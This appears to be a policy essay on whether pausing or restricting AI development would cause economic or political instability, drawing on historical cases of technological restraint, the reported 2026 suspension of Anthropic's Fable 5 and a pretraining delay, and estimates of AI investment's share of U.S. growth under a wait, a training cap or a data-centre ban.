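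The figures support this argument. American power plants generated about twice as much electricity from coal in 2000 as in 1978. Nuclear power's share of electricity fell about 36 percentage points short of the forecast, a gap equal to roughly two-thirds of coal's share in 2000. A 2023 study in *Science* by Lucas Henneman and colleagues attributed about 460,000 deaths among older Americans between 1999 and 2020 to fine particles from coal plants. More reactors would have prevented only some of these deaths, since they would not have replaced coal everywhere and coal plants could have installed better filters sooner.

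However, this harm did not amount to instability. The American economy kept growing after the last reactor orders, and other industries continued to innovate. Even nuclear output nearly tripled between 1978 and 2000 as utilities finished the plants they had already started. France, which built reactors quickly in the 1970s and 1980s, had cleaner electricity but was not obviously more politically stable. A society can make a harmful mistake about one technology without coming close to collapse.

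The post applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that if development stopped today, existing models would still produce disinformation and automate jobs, but without the productivity gains that could pay for a universal basic income or other help. However, stronger models could also automate more work, and nobody has guaranteed that their owners would share the gains. The post concludes only that stopping and continuing both carry risks, and that which is riskier is open to debate.

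In an AI pause, the equivalent of coal would be whatever people used in place of the AI that was held back. If customers relied on the previous model or on human workers, the harm would mostly be lost convenience and income. If they turned to a model from a less careful company or another country, the pause could increase the risks it was meant to reduce.

### The interruptions of 2026

Governments and companies have also begun to hold back AI. On June 12, 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the company's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

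The government feared that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and reach abilities useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic replied that the technique it had been shown found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the fuller text of its statement reprinted in *Anthropic responds to Fable 5, Mythos 5 suspension* (Davison, 2026). It also described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

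According to *fables return and fallout*, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both models on June 30. Anthropic announced that it would start restoring access the next day (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 was therefore unavailable for about nineteen days, though *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports "twenty days". Customers then had half their normal weekly allowance until July 7.

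In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and help develop standards for future models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026). Several news outlets thought the government had also relented because foreign rivals might gain ground while a leading American model was offline, though The Next Web treats this as analysis and not an official explanation. If the outlets were right, concern about falling behind shortened even a three-week restriction, as Hoffman's model would predict.

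The interruption affected more than one company but was still incomplete. At the government's request, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of approved customers in late June (Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026)). Older models from both companies remained on sale, and neither order stopped anyone from developing the next ones. Because the episode was a brief withdrawal of products that had close substitutes, it provides little evidence about the effects of a long pause in development. The main reported harm was commercial, since paying customers had to go elsewhere.

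The second interruption was a delay, though some people called it a halt. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company needed time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files a thief would need to copy it. He said that no incident had prompted the decision.

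Anthropic kept its current models available during the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from work on stronger models to work that included alignment (Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic could afford the delay, having raised $81 billion in its stock market debut eleven days earlier (Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

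Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He thinks American companies lead Chinese ones by at most six to twelve months, and six weeks is between about an eighth and a quarter of that. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. The announcement does not settle that question. As of early December, the delay still has weeks left. The delay has not taken anything away from customers, so there is no reason to expect it to cause unrest.

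### Why restraint usually looks harmless

Lists of successful restraint give too favorable a picture, because governments tend to abandon restrictions that hurt people, and bans that last thirty years are usually ones that few voters notice. The June order on Fable 5 ended in less than three weeks, while bans on human cloning, which place no burden on most people, have lasted almost three decades. natezsharpe points out that many of the agreements people cite date from about 1963 to 1975, which may have been an unusually good time for international cooperation.

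Most of the restraints affected small parts of the economy. No hospital or factory depended on human cloning, and Europeans could buy plenty of food without growing modified crops. Electricity is far more important, but consumers get the same electricity from coal as from uranium. The cases therefore show that a society can give up one way of meeting a need when it has others, but they provide much less evidence about giving up a technology that has no substitute.

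Printing in the Ottoman Empire comes closer to a case of holding back a technology with many uses. Jewish printers were working in Istanbul by the 1490s, but Muslims did not open a press there for books in Ottoman Turkish until the 1720s. Writers have often blamed bans by two sultans, but historians now doubt the evidence for them. Scribes, readers and scholars may have preferred manuscripts. The empire made little use of printing for more than two centuries, yet it conquered Egypt and Hungary during that time and survived until 1922. Slow adoption may have held back education and later weakened the empire against its rivals, but it did not cause an early breakdown.

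Ming China is a clearer case of a restriction causing violence. The government had banned private overseas trade since the fourteenth century, but officials enforced the ban loosely until about 1550, when they began a serious effort to suppress smuggling. Pirate attacks on the coast then rose sharply, and many of the pirates were Chinese traders who had lost their livelihoods. James Kung and Chicheng Ma found in 2014 that attacks increased more in areas well suited to silk production, which had more trade to lose. Piracy declined after the government legalized much of the trade in 1567.

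The sea ban restricted trade rather than an invention, but it suggests an important difference between taking away something people already live on and delaying something they have never had. The ban took income from armed men who owned ships, whereas the pause in recombinant DNA research delayed a new source of insulin for patients who could still use insulin from pigs and cattle.

By this reasoning, a pause on training new models should cause less unrest than a ban on models already in use, and a ban will become riskier as more businesses depend on them. During a pause, businesses could manage with existing models, but an army may not be able to if a foreign rival has newer ones.

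## What halting AI development would do to the economy

A pause in AI development could put people out of work even if every existing model stayed in use, because companies now spend enormous sums preparing for the next ones. If they suddenly stopped building data centers and buying chips, builders, chipmakers and shareholders would lose income, even if nobody needed better models. Bostrom's version of the instability argument includes a recession of this kind, which could happen without a slowdown in technology as a whole. Its severity would depend on how much of current growth comes from AI spending and how much of that spending a policy would stop.

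### How much growth comes from AI

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The bureau had first estimated third-quarter growth at 3.4%. Growth in the second quarter was 2.2%. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment contributed about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026)).

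But much of that spending goes abroad, and gross domestic product (GDP) counts only what a country produces. If an American company buys a server for $100,000 and $80,000 of that pays for parts made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100,000 to investment and subtract $80,000 for imports, so the purchase raises American GDP by $20,000.

In *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), US Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen made this subtraction for the whole AI boom. They added the growth contributions of software, data centers, power facilities and computers, then subtracted net imports of computers and parts. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) gives their results for two quarters.

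AI also affects growth through the stock market, because people spend more when their shares rise. In *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, an analysis for the bank ING, Knightley (2026) calculates that American households' financial assets have grown by $33 trillion since the release of ChatGPT. If households spend 1.5 cents more a year for each extra dollar, their yearly spending is now about $500 billion higher. Spread over three and a half years, that increase adds about 0.44 percentage points to annual growth. The table combines the two sources of growth.

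| Percentage points of annualized growth | Last quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related investment | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
| Investment after imports | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Spending out of stock-market gains | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Total | 0.58 | 1.17 |

The figure for stock-market gains is the least certain. Knightley attributes the entire rise in household financial assets to AI, though some of it would have happened anyway. But the economist Menzie Chinn cites research that implies a larger effect. He calculated in *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (Econbrowser, 2026) that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth stopped rising for a year.

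Chinn found that AI investment and AI-related imports roughly canceled out in the third quarter of 2026 (Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026)). This calculation probably understates AI's contribution to growth that quarter because it leaves out the construction of data centers and power stations. Companies may also have imported chips they had not yet installed, which would count as imports and inventories but not as AI investment. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *A 3.4% GDP print hides a ‘haunted’ housing market* that, in the first estimate for the quarter, inventories added 1.6 percentage points to growth while trade subtracted 3.3.

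### Why published shares range so widely

Estimates of AI's share of American growth range from about a third to nearly two-thirds, partly because economists count different things. In Knightley's calculations for the year to the second quarter of 2026, all information-processing equipment, software and data centers together accounted for 50% of growth. Excluding items such as medical instruments and photocopiers reduced the share to 44%, and then subtracting net imports reduced it to 36%. Knightley settled on about a third because some of the remaining computers and software have nothing to do with AI. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, also estimated a third, but included the effect of the stock market (PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026)).

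The choice of period matters as much. Slok's 1.3 points would be only 30% of growth in the third quarter, but 62% in the first quarter of 2026, when the economy grew by 2.1%. EconoTimes does not specify which period the estimate covers. The share becomes almost meaningless when growth is close to zero. The economy grew by just 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). The 0.14 points that AI investment added after imports, though very small, would be 70% of that growth.

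The same problems made estimates for 2025 vary even more widely. Jason Furman of Harvard calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of growth in the first half of that year, but he did not subtract imports, and the rest of the economy was weak at the time. Jan Hatzius of Goldman Sachs said AI investment contributed "basically zero" to growth over the whole year (Gizmodo).

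These shares don't show how much growth would fall if the spending stopped, because data centers compete with other projects for land, electricity, builders and credit. Home building shrank at an annual rate of 3.3% in the third quarter, which *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) attributes to investment in data centers. If that investment fell, some of the workers and materials would go back into housing. Michael Feroli of JPMorgan Chase said, "You can't just take out AI and leave everything else unchanged" (PYMNTS). The transfer would take time, though, and an electrician who specializes in server halls might be out of work for months before finding a job on a housing site.

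### What forecasters expect from a pullback

Capital Economics, a research firm, expects that a loss of investor confidence in AI would take about 0.3 percentage points off American growth without causing a recession, provided that demand for AI services holds up (EconoTimes' *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession* (2026)). Data centers take years to build, so work already under way would continue for some time. Technology companies have also hired relatively few people during the boom, so they have fewer jobs to cut. Capital Economics expects more harm in the economies that supply the equipment, especially Taiwan and Korea.

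Korea's exports in September 2026 were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. Across Asia, the export boom has hidden weak consumer spending. Suddenly halting AI development could therefore cause a contraction in countries that had no say in the decision, even if U.S. growth only slowed.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published a scenario in October in which investors abandon AI. By 2028, this lowers world output by up to 0.4 points, consumption by 0.6 and investment by 1.3, according to 葛 (2026), *IMF答一财：AI概念股若遭抛售恐殃及实体经济*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Wall Street Journal's summary instead gives 1.3 points as the largest possible fall in world growth in 2028. The two accounts may describe different measures, or one may mix up investment and output. The lower figure is closer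 to a similar IMF scenario from January, which took 0.4 points off the world economy in 2026 (fnnews (2026)). World growth is forecast at 3.4% for 2027, so even a loss of 1.3 points would leave the world economy growing, though some countries' economies would shrink.

The IMF did not assign a probability to its scenario. But a pause should be compared with a boom that forecasters already expect to slow. Kurtenbach (2026) reported in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the IMF's main forecast of 2.3% growth for the United States in 2027 assumes that AI demand will moderate. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall in 2028 even without a policy to stop it. The IMF also warned that an AI system running out of control, or a devastating cyberattack using AI, could destroy investors' confidence. A slowdown that made such incidents less likely could therefore prevent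 some crashes.

A financial crisis would be worse than a fall in investment alone, and Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the IMF, has described how AI could lead to one. The largest builders of data centers issued less than 1% of new investment-grade corporate bonds two years ago and now issue 10%. They also invest in AI laboratories, which use the money to rent computing power from them. If one laboratory earned less revenue than expected, losses could pass to the data center builders, their lenders and shareholders abroad (Georgieva (2026), in *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong*). A financial crisis matters for the instability argument because far-right parties have gained much more after banking crises than after ordinary recessions.

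### Railways after 1847 and telecoms after 2000

Investment booms in new technologies ended abruptly in Britain in the 1840s and in the United States around 2000. Britain's railway boom was larger, relative to its economy, than the AI boom is now. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that the United States will spend more than $10 trillion on data centers and related infrastructure over the seven years to 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year (The Wall Street Journal summary). The figures for the earlier booms are approximate, especially for British output.

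| | British railways | American telecoms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak yearly investment | About 7% of GDP in 1847 | About 1.2% of GDP in 2000 |
| Fall in investment | About three-quarters in four years | More than half in three years |
| National output | A short dip at most | A fall of less than 1% in 2001 |
| Jobs | Railway builders fell from about 257,000 in 1847 to 59,000 in 1850 | Unemployment rose from 4% to 6.3% by mid-2003 |
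| Government | The same party held office until 1852 | The president's party gained seats in 2002 |

British investors had usually paid only a deposit on their railway shares and owed the rest in installments. The companies demanded those payments as construction went on, while the country was also paying for grain imports after a bad harvest. A banking panic followed in October 1847. In April 1848 the Chartists, who wanted the vote for all men, held a mass meeting in London, and the government enrolled tens of thousands of special constables to contain it. The meeting was peaceful, and the movement soon declined.

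France fared worse. Its railway boom was smaller, but construction there also stalled in 1847 amid a credit crisis and high food prices, and in February 1848 a revolution overthrew the monarchy. The investment bust was one of several pressures on the state. The failed harvest had hurt far more people than the bust had, and the government had refused to extend the vote beyond a small minority of men. Britain, by contrast, had widened its franchise in 1832 and repealed its tariffs on imported grain in 1846.

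American telecom companies had laid far more fiber-optic cable than anyone needed. Their collapse was part of a wider slump in computers, software and internet shares, so the recession of 2001 cannot be blamed on telecoms alone. The recession was mild, partly because the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% within a year and the government, which had been running a surplus, cut taxes. The terrorist attacks of September 2001 then dominated American politics, making it impossible to isolate the political effect of the bust.

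Railway and telecom companies cut back because they had built more than their customers would pay for. After a deliberate pause in AI development, customers could still want more AI than the existing data centers could supply, which would keep those data centers profitable. Demand for AI services would therefore be more likely to hold up, as Capital Economics' mild forecast requires. But a railway line from 1847 could carry trains for a century, while AI chips lose most of their value within several years. If a long halt prevented owners from replacing chips, they would have little left to restart with.

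### A wait, a cap and a ban

The proposals would stop very different amounts of spending. Under a wait of 60 to 90 days, like the one Amodei wants, companies could keep building data centers and use their chips to serve customers, test models or do safety research. The main loss would come from the delay in income from better models. If a company would otherwise release a new generation every six months, a 90-day wait each time would make the interval nine months and slow progress by a third. Georgieva thinks AI could add half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. If that gain shrank in proportion, the wait would lower growth by about 0.17 percentage points a year. The actual loss should be smaller, because companies could do some of the next generation's work during the wait, and firms would still be learning to use the models they have.

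A cap on training would limit the computing power a company may use to make a new model. It would not directly stop anyone from buying chips to run existing models, and the same chips can often do both jobs. Spending on data centers would fall to the extent that companies had planned them for larger training runs or had counted on better models to attract enough customers to use them. A cap high enough to allow the next generation of models might have little effect for a year or two, but one below today's largest runs would probably make share prices fall immediately.

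How far share prices fell would depend on whether investors expected the halt to delay profits or eliminate them. Suppose investors value a dollar received next year 8% less than a dollar now, and a policy delays all of a company's future profits by the same amount of time. A 90-day delay would lower the company's value by about 2%, and a two-year delay by about 15%. If investors believed the restriction would be permanent, they would value those profits at zero.

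A ban on new data centers would hit investment hardest. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, wants a pause on new construction there (EconoTimes), though a ban in one state would mostly move construction to others. The effect would also depend on how much the ban covered. Computers account for most of a data center's cost, as Knightley and the Federal Reserve economists both point out, so a large part of the spending could continue if owners could still install newer chips in existing buildings. If the ban also stopped unfinished projects, builders and equipment makers would lose their orders at once.

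The next table shows the first year of each policy under one set of assumptions. AI spending is 3.6% of a $33 trillion economy, half of that spending goes on imports, and households spend 1.5 cents less for each dollar of wealth they lose. Without the policy, the economy would have grown by 2.3%. The falls in AI spending and share values are invented.

| Policy | AI spending below forecast | Fall in share values | Points lost from investment | Points lost from consumption | Growth that remains |
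|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day wait | 5% | $2 trillion | 0.09 | 0.09 | 2.1% |
| Strict cap on training | 25% | $10 trillion | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.4% |
| Ban that halts unfinished data centers | 75% | $20 trillion | 1.35 | 0.91 | 0.0% |

On these assumptions, a wait barely slows growth, a cap slows it noticeably, and a ban stops it. The table leaves out the further cuts people make when they lose jobs or customers. If these increased each loss by half, growth would be about 0.9% under the cap, and output would shrink by about 1% under the ban. Housing and other industries would offset some of the loss by using the workers and materials that AI no longer needed. A ban would be much milder if it let companies finish what they had started. Spreading its direct losses evenly over three years would leave growth at about 1.5% a year.

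The cap could also cause a contraction if it set off defaults on AI companies' bonds and leases, and lenders then refused credit to other firms. The 90-day wait alone is unlikely to do this unless some companies are too short of cash to survive a quarter's delay in income. Investors might also sell if they saw the wait as the first of many restrictions.

### How governments could soften the blow

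The simplest protection is to limit the policy to what safety requires. A government worried about the training of stronger models has no reason to stop a half-built data center that will mostly serve existing ones. It could exempt projects already under construction, announce a cap well before it takes effect and state the conditions for lifting it. Companies would then have time to renegotiate their leases and debts, and shareholders would have less reason to assume future profits were gone. However, with advance notice, companies might rush to finish large training runs before the deadline.

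If growth still fell sharply, the usual remedies for a recession would apply. The Economic Policy Institute's *How AI spending is impacting the U.S. economy* recommends that the Federal Reserve cut interest rates and that Congress direct aid to struggling families. Public works such as power lines and housing could employ some of the electricians and builders who now work on data centers.

Governments and central banks have less room to cushion a downturn than they had in 2001. American consumer prices rose 3.8% in the year to October 2026, and strong growth may lead the Federal Reserve to raise rates (Brown). Athanasios Vamvakidis, an IMF official, told Yicai that governments clearly have little room to spend and that central banks will keep focusing on inflation unless a shock pushes prices down. A halt in AI construction might be such a shock. It would reduce demand for memory chips, electrical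 equipment and skilled labor, all of which the boom has made more expensive, so the Federal Reserve could cut rates more safely than after a rise in oil prices.

Government debt is a harder problem to overcome. Public debt worldwide is near its highest level since the aftermath of the Second World War, and long-term borrowing costs have risen in the large rich economies, according to *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026), a Chinese report by 中国证券报 on the IMF's forecasts. A government could still let spending on unemployment benefits rise automatically as people lost their jobs. If it instead cut other spending to protect its budget, it would add austerity to the job losses, and austerity has tended to lead to street protests in Europe.

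Central banks would also need to be ready to lend to sound banks if an AI company's default froze the credit markets, but they would not need to rescue the company or its shareholders. Taiwan and Korea would need different help, because neither can replace American chip orders by cutting its own interest rates. If the United States wanted them to join a slowdown, it could offer dollar loans to their central banks and spread the reduction in orders over several years.
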